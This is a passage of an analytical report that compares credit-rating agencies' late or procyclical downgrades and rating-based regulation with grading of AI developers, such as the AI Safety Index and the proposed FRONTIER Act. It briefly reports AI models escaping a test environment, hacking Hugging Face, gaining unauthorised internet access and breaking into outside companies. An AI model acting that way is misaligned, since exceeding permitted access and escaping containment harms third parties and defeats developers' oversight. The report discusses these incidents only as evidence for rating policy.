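Each reviewer could submit a grade with reasons before seeing anyone else's, then discuss the evidence with the others and submit a final grade. The discussion is useful because a reviewer may have missed a document or misunderstood a test. If the rater published both sets of grades without names, readers could see whether reviewers had moved towards the average and whether new evidence explained the change. Fuchs and Gehring similarly propose that credit agencies disclose when and why a committee departed from the analyst's first recommendation.

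Sealing grades is harder between organizations. A new index appears months after the last one, and its reviewers have probably read the earlier results. Raters could reduce this influence by agreeing on a common publication date or lodging their grades with a third party in advance. Neither step would stop them from relying on the same evidence, so each rater also needs some source of its own, such as interviews with former staff or its own tests.

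Publishing the spread of grades would show where reviewers disagreed, but a narrow spread doesn't prove they were right. Seven reviewers who share a background may all make the same mistake. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of their seven grades is only as accurate as the average of 1.75 independent ones. Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps, because the average of even a thousand such grades would be no more accurate than the average of two independent ones.

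Lowering the correlation does much more. If it fell to 0.2, the same seven reviewers would be worth 3.2 independent ones. This is the statistical case for a mixed panel, and for Fuchs and Gehring's advice to use agencies from different countries and cultures. The summer 2026 panel includes academics in Canada, the United States, Britain and China, but nobody from a university in continental Europe, where Mistral, the lowest-ranked company, is based. Mistral's lack of a safety framework explains its score better than reviewers' unfamiliarity with the company does, but a French reviewer would make that easier to establish. Variety in views about AI risk probably matters more than variety in nationality, and the panel looks less varied in its views.

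Disclosing reviewers' affiliations lets readers look for bias if they can connect affiliations with grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes each reviewer's biography but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether reviewers with a role in advocacy graded more harshly than the others. It could publish separate averages for the two groups. With only seven reviewers, however, a careful reader might work out who gave which grade, and reviewers who fear retaliation from a company might grade more leniently. A larger panel would make it easier to publish these averages while keeping individual grades anonymous.

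Evaluators that work inside companies should disclose family ties, recent employers and shareholdings, and explain who decided that a tie was acceptable. Someone married to a director of the company under investigation should not lead the work. Barring everybody with a friend at a frontier developer would leave too few qualified people, so a colleague without such ties could check their main conclusions instead.

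A mixed panel also needs common definitions, or its members will disagree for the same reasons as ESG raters. The Future of Life Institute could keep the indicators and evidence the same and ask a second panel to grade the same companies. Someone who doubts the institute's view of AI risk should choose that panel. If the two panels gave similar grades for governance but very different ones for existential safety, readers would know that the existential safety grades depended on the graders' outlook.

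## Late downgrades that deepen a crisis

A rating agency can deepen a crisis by downgrading a government in the middle of it. Investors may respond by demanding higher interest, which worsens the government's finances and makes the downgrade look justified. Critics have accused the agencies of doing this in East Asia in 1997 and in the euro area after 2009, but economists still disagree about whether they did.

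### How a downgrade can feed itself

The loop works through the primary balance, which is what a government collects in a year minus everything it spends except interest. Debt grows each year by the interest rate, r, while the economy grows by g. To keep its debt at the same share of the economy, the government needs a primary surplus of:

(r − g) / (1 + g) × debt

Suppose a government's debt is 120% of GDP (the country's yearly output) and GDP grows 2% a year. At an interest rate of 4%, the government needs a surplus before interest payments of about 2.4% of GDP to keep its debt ratio from rising. At 7%, it needs 5.9%. If it can't raise taxes or cut spending by the difference, the ratio climbs and the agencies have a reason to downgrade it again.

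Tax rises and spending cuts can also shrink the economy. If growth falls to −2% while the interest rate is 7%, the required surplus is 11% of GDP. But the recession alone, with interest still at 4%, would raise it to 7.3%. A government can therefore get into serious trouble even if no agency downgrades it.

Long maturities slow the loop because a higher market rate applies only to new bonds. Suppose the government in this example replaces an eighth of its debt each year. One year after the market rate jumps to 7%, its average interest rate is still below 4.4%. The required surplus is then 2.8% of GDP, rising to 3.7% after three years. But the government must find buyers every year for new bonds worth 15% of GDP. If investors refuse to lend at any interest rate, it runs out of cash long before its average interest rate becomes a problem.

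### South Korea in 1997

South Korea's government owed little in 1997, but the country's banks and companies had borrowed heavily in short-term dollar loans. By autumn, foreign lenders were refusing to renew those loans. Moody's had rated the government A1 since 1990, and S&P had raised it to AA- in 1995. When South Korea asked the IMF for a rescue on 21 November, Moody's had not changed its rating and S&P had cut its rating by one notch. Most of the downgrades came in the next five weeks.

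| Agency | Before the crisis | End of November | End of December | Notches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | A1 | A3 | Ba1 | 6 |
| S&P | AA- | A- | B+ | 10 |
| Fitch | AA- | A | B- | 12 |

The agencies later admitted mistakes but blamed the novelty of the crisis, according to *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz, 1999). Earlier crises had usually begun with government overspending, and the agencies' methods paid little attention to private borrowers. After the crisis, Moody's began comparing a country's short-term foreign debt with its currency reserves. The lack of attention to private borrowers explains why the agencies were late, but not why their ratings of the same country were five notches apart at the end of the year.

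If the downgrades deepened South Korea's crisis, they must have done so mainly through its banks. The government had no dollar bonds outstanding before the crisis, so it had no dollar interest rate for a downgrade to raise. But a lower sovereign rating gave foreign lenders another reason to demand repayment from South Korean banks. In late December 1997, within days of the country receiving its lowest ratings, the IMF and creditor governments agreed to speed up their loans, and foreign banks began renewing theirs. S&P restored the country's investment-grade rating in January 1999.

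### Greece from 2009 to 2012

Greece's trouble began with its government. S&P's ratings followed this course:

- January 2009: S&P cut Greece from A to A-.
- December 2009: it cut the grade to BBB+, two months after a new government revealed a deficit far larger than its predecessor had reported.
- April 2010: it cut Greece three notches to BB+, four days after the government asked for a rescue.
- March to July 2011: four more downgrades took the grade to CC.
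- February 2012: S&P declared a selective default as Greece prepared to impose losses on its bondholders.

Moody's was slower. It still rated Greece A3 when other euro countries and the IMF agreed to rescue the country in May 2010, and it cut the rating by four notches in June.

False statistics partly excuse the delay in downgrading Greece, but its public debt had been high for years. *Understanding sovereign rating movements in euro area countries* (Brůha, Karber and colleagues, 2017) found the same delay in other countries. Moody's began downgrading Portugal and Spain only in 2010 and Italy only in 2011, long after their debt ratios had started to rise.

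Greece's debt was mostly long-term, but it had to repay a bond of about €8.5 billion on 19 May 2010 and couldn't borrow the money at a rate it could afford. After the rescue, it relied mainly on official loans, so the downgrades of 2011 had little direct effect on the government's cost of new long-term borrowing. They could still frighten depositors and weaken banks that held its bonds. The case that downgrades and financial stress reinforced each other is stronger for the months before the rescue than for 2011, the year with the most downgrades.

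### Whether the agencies overreacted

Ferri and colleagues made the best-known case against the agencies. They built a formula from economic data on 17 countries between 1989 and 1998 and compared its predictions with Moody's grades. Before the crisis, Moody's rated South Korea about two notches higher than the formula predicted, and Thailand one or two notches higher. Afterwards, Moody's rated both countries lower than predicted, and the predicted grades were never junk. Ferri and colleagues suggest that the agencies became too strict because they wanted to repair the reputations they had damaged by missing the crisis. The paper does not test this motive.

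The size of the overreaction is less certain than Ferri and colleagues' conclusion implies. Their formula explained only about a third of the variation in grades, whereas Cantor and Packer's explained more than 90% on a different set of countries. Ferri and colleagues also matched each country's lowest grade of the year with economic data for the whole year. South Korea's crisis broke in November 1997 and its lowest grade came in late December, so even a fair downgrade would have looked excessive against data that mostly describe the months before the crisis.

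In 1998 the formula's predictions fell towards the actual grades. Ferri and colleagues suggest this may have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the predictions would also have fallen towards the grades if the agencies had reacted to bad news before it appeared in the annual statistics.

Mora (2006), in *Sovereign credit ratings*, re-examined the episode and agreed that ratings had been too high before the crisis. But during the crisis they were roughly in line with what the economic data predicted, and afterwards they rose more slowly than the economies recovered. Mora therefore concluded that ratings were sticky (they moved too little) rather than procyclical (amplifying the cycle). Kaminsky and Schmukler note that in a 2001 version of the paper, Mora had accepted that ratings were procyclical but doubted that they had raised borrowing costs.

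Later evidence supports the idea that upgrades come slowly. Lennkh and Moshammer (2018), in *An Analysis of the Degree, Changes and Source of Moody's Judgement*, studied 74 governments from 2003 to 2016. They found that Moody's tended to downgrade in the same year as bad economic news but upgrade about a year after good news. Lennkh had moved to Scope, a competitor of Moody's, by the time the study appeared.

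El-Shagi (2010), in *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises*, disputes the alleged loop because the downgrades came too late to have done much to accelerate the crisis. In most of the Asian countries hit hardest, agencies cut ratings very shortly before the crisis ended, and some continued after recovery had begun. South Korea fits this account only partly, because the heaviest cuts came in December, when foreign banks were still deciding whether to renew their loans.

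The European evidence is just as divided. In *PIGS or Lambs?*, Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011) studied Fitch's ratings of 26 rich countries from 1999 to 2010. In 2009 and 2010, Fitch rated Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain 2.3 notches lower than other countries with the same economic data. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, the gap shrank to 1.3 notches.

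Brůha and colleagues, writing for the European Central Bank, studied seven euro countries and concluded that most downgrades matched the countries' economic decline. Some ratings fell lower than their model predicted, which they think corrected the agencies' earlier optimism. Growth had fallen before downgrades but did not, on average, fall further in the six quarters afterwards. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop between downgrades and economic decline, though rescue loans may have hidden some of the damage.

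Url's *Rating Agencies* (2012), an Austrian study, found no vicious circle of rising interest rates and downgrades in four countries on Europe's periphery between 1994 and 2011. Changes in international investors' appetite for risk explained more than half of the movement in the gap between these governments' interest rates and a safe country's rate.

On balance, the evidence that ratings were too high before both crises is much stronger than the evidence that they were too low during them. This matters for reform because an agency that overreacts needs to downgrade more gently during a crisis, while one that is late needs to downgrade sooner.

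### Separating a grade from the news behind it

A downgrade and a rise in interest rates often have the same cause. S&P cut Greece to junk four days after Greece requested a rescue, so investors who sold Greek bonds that week could have been reacting to the request, the downgrade or both. Investors may also sell because they expect a downgrade, in which case the interest rate rises before the downgrade that caused it.

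One common test is whether past rating changes help to predict later interest rates. Gärtner and colleagues applied it to weekly data and reported that they did in Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain, and that in two of the four, past interest rates did not help to predict later rating changes. This doesn't prove that downgrades caused interest rates to change, because a downgrade might come before bad news that was on its way regardless.

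Gärtner and colleagues also estimated how much the unexplained 2.3 notches added to the four governments' borrowing costs. They assigned the same markdown to all four countries in both years and none to any other country, so their estimate can't separate the effect of the markdown from that of anything else that worried investors about those four countries in those years, such as hidden deficits or failing banks. Their estimate for the remaining rating differences is more informative because these vary by country and year. A rating one notch lower than the economic data could explain was associated with an interest rate 0.23 to 0.33 percentage points higher.

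Lennkh and Moshammer measured the other half of the loop, how ratings move with yields. In the euro area, a rise of one percentage point in a government's bond yield, the return that investors demand, was associated with a Moody's rating more than 1.5 notches lower. If both estimates were purely causal, a one-point rise would lower the rating by 1.5 notches, which would raise the yield by up to another 0.5 points and lead to a further cut. Each round would be smaller than the last, and the total rise could approach two points, double the original shock.

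Below investment grade, the loop could be stronger. Ferri and colleagues cite Moody's figures from 1994 in which going from Aaa to Baa3 added about one percentage point to yields, and the next two notches added another. At half a point per notch, a one-point shock grows to four points by the same calculation. These totals are probably too high, because each estimate also includes the effect of news that moved ratings and yields together.

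A central bank's promise can also break the loop. Brůha and colleagues cite research showing that, after 2012, the interest rates of the troubled euro countries gradually returned towards their pre-crisis levels while their ratings stayed low. The European Central Bank had by then promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and investors evidently gave that promise more weight than the agencies' ratings.

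### Stable grades and sudden cuts

Rating agencies are slow to downgrade partly by choice. They say they rate "through the cycle", meaning they try to ignore an ordinary boom or recession and change a grade only when a borrower's long-run ability to pay has changed. Investors want this stability because rules that refer to ratings can force them to sell after a downgrade, as BIS's *Sovereign credit ratings* explains.

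Suppose a government's creditworthiness falls from A by one notch in each of five quarters, and rating agencies cannot tell at first whether the decline is permanent. A prompt agency cuts its rating five times, ending at BB+. A patient agency waits for proof that the decline is permanent, then cuts its rating by five notches at once. If the government had recovered after two quarters, the prompt agency would have made two unnecessary cuts and two upgrades to reverse them, while the patient agency would have been right to wait.

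Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found that through-the-cycle ratings were steadier at first but more prone to sudden, large downgrades and worse at predicting defaults. Testing borrowers against a harsher crisis went about halfway towards preventing the sudden downgrades, because it kept ratings lower in good times. Agencies could still choose to delay changes.

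The IMF had reached a similar view in its October 2010 study of sovereign ratings. It found that governments that defaulted were already in speculative grade a year before, so the ratings did give some warning. But attempts to smooth ratings often had the opposite effect. The fund's summary, *Reducing Role of Credit Ratings Would Aid Markets*, put much of the blame on investors who relied too heavily on ratings and sold abruptly after downgrades. It also blamed the agencies for paying too little attention to the make-up of a government's debt and to costs it might have to take on later, such as rescuing banks. Another IMF paper, *Are Rating Agencies Powerful?*, concluded that ratings affect what governments pay to borrow.

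### How far the AI Safety Index lags

The AI Safety Index is late for a simpler reason, which is that nobody updates its grades between editions. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions, five to eight months apart, and evidence for the latest closed on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's overall grade was still C in early December, although a lot had happened at the company:

- In July it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.
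- On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as Axios reported at the time.
- From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.
- In late September Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its standards in alignment tests.

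OpenAI's old C reflects none of these events. The hack and the unplanned internet access are signs of weak containment, but stopping work and withholding a model are what the index's reviewers want a developer to do when it finds a serious problem. An updated index might have lowered OpenAI's grade for current harms and raised its grade for risk assessment.

More frequent editions would not remove all the delay. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months before anybody noticed. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Some of them probably happened before the index's cutoff, but reviewers could not have known. Sovereign analysts had the same problem with Greece's false deficit figures.

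Averaging also makes the overall grade slow to change. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C begins at 2.0. If reviewers had cut its grade for current harms by a full letter after the hack, its score would have fallen by only 0.17 and it would still have had a C overall. To drop to a C-, it would have to lose about 1.7 points in total across the six domains.

The index can't be accused of inflating grades in good times, since its highest is a C+. But its reviewers could overreact to embarrassment, as Ferri and colleagues suspected the credit agencies did. Two companies the reviewers had ranked at the top turned out to have lost control of their agents, and the reviewers might grade both more harshly in the next edition than the evidence justifies.

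### Could a downgrade make an AI developer less safe?

An AI version of the loop might begin when an incident leads raters to downgrade a developer. Customers would leave, or insurers would raise their prices or withdraw cover. With less money, the developer would cut spending on safety, making another incident more likely.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and spends $200 million of it (2%) on safety. After a downgrade, customers who provided a fifth of its income leave. If the developer still spends 2%, its safety budget falls to $160 million just when it has a flaw to repair. It would have to spend at least 2.5% to avoid a cut.

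This loop is weaker than the sovereign one because managers can break it. A government that pays more interest has less money for everything else, whatever its ministers want. A developer that loses customers can still protect its safety staff and delay a new product, and many developers can also draw on investors' money. Losing customers also removes some risk, because fewer people are using the faulty model. The danger would be greatest at a company that was short of cash and trying to catch up with competitors.

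A downgrade could also force a developer to fix its safety faults. If a large customer refused to renew its contract until the developer fixed its containment, safety work would become the quickest way to recover the income. A downgrade works best this way when the rater names a specific fault and will check the repair soon. A developer that must wait seven months for a new grade has less reason to hurry, and its customers may have left by then.

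A downgrade can also push customers toward a more dangerous supplier, for example if they leave a developer graded C for one graded F. Raters should therefore publish grades for close competitors at the same time, as the AI Safety Index does.

### Whether anyone acts on AI grades

There is very little evidence that any AI grade has changed anyone's conduct. Nobody appears to have documented a customer cancelling a contract, or an insurer changing its price, because of a developer's place in an index. The AIUC-1 certificate is linked to insurance but is rarely a rating of a frontier developer. Freedman and Hadfield say insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. They are campaigning for a law that would create one, but their claim is consistent with the lack of documented cases.

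For developers, the main evidence is still Max Tegmark's claim about discussions inside the companies. He also told Axios that the companies showed almost no interest in the institute's survey at first, but more than half answered the latest one, which is a real change, though a small one.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The index may have encouraged this, but the institute notes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. We therefore can't tell from Meta's improvement whether the index or the law mattered. While the institute was grading them, four of the leading companies also weakened their promises to pause development.

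OpenAI is a similar case. In July the institute advised it to assess the risks of internal use before giving staff across the company access to a model. By November OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use. But between those dates it had a serious hack and two pauses, which are more likely to have prompted the change than a recommendation in an index.

The institute could test its influence by keeping a public record of every recommendation and whether the company adopted it. To separate its effect from the effects of laws and incidents, it could choose at random which of several equally useful recommendations to publicize for each company. If companies adopted the publicized ones more often, publicity would be the likely reason. With nine companies, detecting a modest effect would take several years of results.

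For now, downgrading an AI developer too late or too far can't do much economic damage, and even an accurate downgrade can't force the developer to fix much. Both would change if customers or insurers began to rely on the ratings.

### Review dates, watch notices and triggers

The European Union tried to make sovereign downgrades less disruptive by fixing their dates. Agencies must review sovereign ratings at least every six months and each December publish a calendar for the coming year. Announcements come on Fridays after European markets close, which gives investors a weekend to read the reasons. An agency may depart from the calendar if its other legal duties require it, but it must explain why.

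A fixed calendar for rating announcements prevents an agency from choosing the worst day of a crisis for an announcement it could have made earlier, and it makes it easier to notice when an agency has said nothing for a long time. It also helps researchers, because a date fixed months in advance doesn't depend on that week's news. But it doesn't improve the analysis. An agency that misses a danger in March may miss it again in September, and if it notices the danger in April, it may be tempted to wait for the September date.

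AI developers change too quickly for raters to rely on scheduled reviews alone. Even with a review every three months, OpenAI's grade would have stayed the same for weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Raters could also issue watch notices, as credit agencies do. On the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Future of Life Institute could have marked the company's grade "under review" and named the domains in question. That would have warned readers while giving reviewers time to learn the facts before reaching a verdict.

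A watch notice needs a deadline, because otherwise a rater could leave it in place for months and claim to have been right whatever happened. It can also alarm customers as much as a downgrade would, so a rater should issue one only for reasons it has published in advance. Suitable triggers might include:

- an AI system gaining access to outside computers without permission;
- a developer weakening or withdrawing a safety commitment;
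- the release of a new flagship model;
- a pause in training or a cancelled release for safety reasons.

The last trigger should not imply that a downgrade is likely. A review after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra might have raised its grade, and the institute should be as quick to recognise a good decision as a bad one. Lennkh and Moshammer found that Moody's was slower to upgrade than to downgrade, which suggests that raters will need a rule requiring equal speed.

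Reviews after incidents would also require money and time. The index's volunteer reviewers could not repeat the full assessment every few weeks. A smaller standing panel could reassess only the affected domain within, say, 30 days, and leave the rest for the next full edition.

The most serious risk is that triggers would discourage honesty. Freedman and Hadfield stress that the public learned of the July incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. If disclosure reliably led to a watch notice and a lower grade, the next company might keep quiet. Separate grades for disclosure and behaviour would reduce this risk, because a developer that promptly reported an incident could gain on disclosure while losing on behaviour. A rater should also penalize concealment much more heavily than the incident, though it can do so only if somebody outside the company finds out.

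## Ratings written into law

AI developers can ignore a bad grade because no law attaches a consequence to it. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would change that. Credit ratings gained legal consequences over about seventy years, and governments have tried since 2008 to remove those consequences, with partial success.

### How private opinions became legal tests

In 1931 the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value a bond at what they had paid for it if at least one agency rated it BBB or better. Banks had to write lower-rated bonds down towards their market price, which in the Depression was often far below cost. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from investing in bonds classed as "speculative" in recognised rating manuals. Regulators used the agencies' ratings because they needed a quick way to sort thousands of bonds and the agencies had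 already rated them.

These rules didn't specify which agencies' ratings counted. The SEC faced that question in 1975, when it let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds and had to guard against firms that would sell a AAA rating to anyone. It counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), a term the rule did not define, and its staff confirmed by letter that Moody's, S&P and Fitch qualified. In practice, an agency had to show that major users of ratings already relied on it, which was hard for newcomers because those users wanted ratings that counted under the rules. The SEC recognised only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers absorbed all four.

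Congress and regulators then wrote the NRSRO label into rules on money market funds, mortgage securities and bank capital. A 2006 law replaced the staff letters with formal registration but barred the SEC from regulating the agencies' methods, so the government could decide whose ratings counted but not how the agencies produced them.

### The cliff in bank capital rules

In 2004 banking supervisors from the main financial centres agreed on Basel II, international standards that set how much capital a bank needs. Capital is money from a bank's owners that can absorb losses before depositors suffer. Under the simplest method, the standardised approach, a bank looked up the risk weight for a bond's rating, multiplied its holding by that weight, and held capital worth at least 8% of the result.

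Suppose a bank held 100 million of a government's bonds. At a rating of BBB-, the risk weight was 50%, so the bank needed 4 million of capital (8% of 50 million). At BB+, one notch lower, the risk weight was 100% and the bank needed 8 million. The table shows the capital required for each 100 million held.

| Rating | Government bonds | Tranche of a structured product |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 0 | 1.6 million |
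| A+ to A- | 1.6 million | 4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 4 million | 8 million |
| BB+ to BB- | 8 million | 28 million |
| B+ to B- | 8 million | 100 million |
| Below B- | 12 million | 100 million |

A cliff effect is a large consequence of a small change in grade. The cut from BBB- to BB+ doubled the requirement, while a two-notch cut from BBB+ to BBB- left it unchanged. Yet in S&P's records, governments rated BB defaulted within three years only slightly more often than those rated BBB. A bank with no spare capital could bring its requirement back to 4 million by selling half its bonds. If many banks did so in the same week, the bonds' price would fall and the government would have to pay more to borrow.

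This cliff applied mainly to foreign-currency debt. Supervisors could set a lower weight for government debt in the country's own currency, and the European Union set it at zero for its members. Downgrades of Greece therefore did not raise the capital that euro-area banks needed to hold against Greek bonds under this method.

Capital requirements rose much more steeply for structured products as ratings fell. They more than tripled between BBB- and BB+, and at B+ a bank had to hold capital equal to the tranche's full value. Banks also had a strong reason to want high ratings. American rules from 2001 required them to hold $4 million of capital against $100 million of ordinary home mortgages, but only $1.6 million against $100 million of AAA securities backed by similar mortgages.

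Central banks also lent only against collateral with a high enough rating, so a downgrade could abruptly make a bond ineligible. The European Central Bank (ECB) accepted a government's bonds if at least one recognised agency rated them above its minimum. From early 2012 until September 2017, DBRS was the only one of the ECB's four recognised agencies that rated Portugal investment grade. A single downgrade by DBRS, the smallest of the four, could have shut Portuguese bonds out of the ECB's ordinary lending and its bond purchases.

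In May 2010 the ECB suspended its minimum rating requirement for Greek bonds before further downgrades could disqualify them. The waiver protected Greek banks, which relied on those bonds to borrow. It also showed that officials may abandon an automatic rule just when it is about to take effect. An AI regulator could be tempted to do the same if a failed assessment automatically shut down a model that thousands of businesses used.

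### Selling permission instead of information

The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that agencies were selling "regulatory licences" more than information. A high grade let investors hold a bond on easier legal terms, so an issuer would pay for it even if nobody believed it. This could explain why agencies remained so profitable although their grades often lagged behind bond prices, and why investors did not abandon them after 2008, even though the reputation models predicted they would.

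Two facts weaken Partnoy's argument. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, before the SEC created the NRSRO label, so issuers were willing to pay for ratings without it. Regulators also relied on ratings of companies and governments, and those ratings were far less inflated than the ratings of structured products.

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) offers an answer to the second objection. In its model, investors understand the agency's incentives and are not fooled. The agency decides how much to spend on analysis, and regulation makes a high grade valuable in itself. If the legal benefit is large enough, the agency stops investigating and gives everyone a high grade.

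In a simplified example with invented figures, an agency rates 100 securities, of which 60 are sound, and careful analysis costs 1 per security. Issuers pay 5 for an informative high grade, plus the value of its legal benefit. If the agency gives all 100 securities a high grade without analyzing them, the grades carry no information and issuers pay only for the legal benefit.

| Legal benefit of each high grade | Profit from careful analysis | Profit from giving everyone a high grade |
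|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 320 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 680 | 800 |

The agency stops investigating once the legal benefit exceeds 5. For more complex securities that cost 2 each to analyze, it stops once the benefit exceeds 2.5. The same capital rule could therefore leave corporate ratings mostly honest and ruin the ratings of CDOs. In the full model, reducing the legal benefit can make ratings either more or less informative, so giving ratings legal weight is not always harmful.

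It is hard to test whether investors value the legal benefit, because a better grade usually also reflects good news about the borrower. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, separated the two by studying DBRS, which had already rated some American companies when the SEC recognised it as an NRSRO in February 2003. Its ratings of those companies were public before and after that date, but they counted under the rules only afterwards.

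After regulators recognised DBRS, borrowing costs fell for companies that it rated more favourably than the other agencies did. Each notch of difference lowered those costs by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. Recognition might also have persuaded investors that DBRS was a better agency, but the effect was larger near the investment-grade boundary, where the rules mattered most, which favours the regulatory explanation. The study shows that investors pay for legal status, but not that DBRS or any other agency inflated grades to sell it.

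### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act gave US federal agencies a year to find every rule that relied on credit ratings, and required them to replace the ratings with another standard. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers and later from its rule for money market funds. Bank regulators redefined an investment-grade bond as one whose issuer has an adequate capacity to pay, and required banks to judge this themselves.

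For foreign governments' bonds, US bank regulators switched to country risk scores from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. These scores still translate into risk weights of 0%, 20%, 50%, 100% and 150%, so a small change in score can cause a large change in the capital banks must hold. Most rich members have no score and get a weight of zero unless they have recently defaulted. The new rule is therefore less likely to trigger a wave of selling during a crisis in a rich country, but it also gives less warning of one.

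Section 939A did not bind state insurance regulators, who still use ratings for most corporate bonds. Starting in 2009, they replaced ratings for mortgage securities with loss estimates commissioned from the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that the change removed the capital insurers had held against unexpected losses on these securities. Insurers then became much more likely to keep mortgage securities that agencies had downgraded. The change prevented forced sales but left insurers less protected against a second collapse. Independent estimates can still lead to a weak rule if the regulator sets the requirement too low.

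The European Union chose a softer approach in 2013. It forbade banks, insurers and funds to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings and required them to make their own assessments. It also aimed to delete ratings from EU financial rules by 2020 if it could find suitable alternatives. Ratings still determine many capital requirements in the EU. The international bank standards agreed in 2017 also keep ratings. They require banks to do their own checks as well, which can raise a risk weight but not lower it.

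Governments return to ratings when they need to act quickly. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds for the first time, and it used the major agencies' investment-grade ratings to decide which companies qualified. Officials had only days to design the programme and had no list of creditworthy companies of their own. A government that needed to judge dozens of AI models in an emergency might also adopt whatever grades already existed.

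### The FRONTIER Act

The main U.S. proposal to give AI assessments legal force is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and sets heavier duties for bigger companies. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million over three years and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

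The IVO has a harder job than the auditor, because it must judge whether the developer's safety framework is good enough. It gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work covers models that the developer uses only internally. It must report at least every six months, on this timetable:

- Day 0: the IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously.
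- By day 14: the developer tells the IVO how it will fix any weaknesses.
- By day 21: the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
- By day 30: the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the department and the developer. This would remove much of the delay seen in credit ratings and the AI Safety Index. But the bill requires only the regular reports to be published, so the department could know that a finding no longer holds while customers still rely on the favourable version on the developer's website.

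An adverse report doesn't stop a release. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access or misleading the department, but no fine simply for failing to fix a reported weakness. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary alone decides whether to suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order can last up to 45 days and a final order 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. Developers can ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court.

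Under the unusual standard that IVOs must apply, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. An IVO that valued the model's benefits at $15 billion would approve it, and one that valued them at $8 billion would not, even if both agreed about the danger. Few safety testers have expertise in forecasting economic benefits, and a developer could look for an IVO with an optimistic forecast.

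Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. One of them, Scott Franklin, says in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect". Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he pressed for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

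The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its latest action as referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

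Even a quick revival would take time to have any effect. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first one with capacity for new clients was licensed. If the law passed in January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days, the deadline would fall in mid-2028 or later.

### What the bill takes from the NRSRO system

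| Question | NRSROs before 2008 | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which raters count? | The SEC, with no formal criteria until 2006 | The Commerce Department, under published rules |
| Who needs a rater? | Issuers that want to sell to regulated investors | Every very large developer |
| Who picks the rater? | The issuer | The developer |
| What does a good result bring by law? | Easier terms for the bond's buyers | No automatic benefit |
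| Can the rated party hide a bad result? | Often, for structured products | Not from the government |
| When must the rater revise its view? | No fixed deadline | Within seven days of deciding that a favourable finding no longer holds |
| What happens if its judgments fail? | It almost never loses recognition | It must lose its licence, with one exception |

Like the NRSRO system, the bill would guarantee demand for the raters' services. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO even if neither they nor their customers valued its opinion, and only the government could admit new competitors. Developers would also choose their IVO, and presumably pay it. The bill bans payments that depend on the outcome of the annual compliance audit, but it leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the department. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient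 one.

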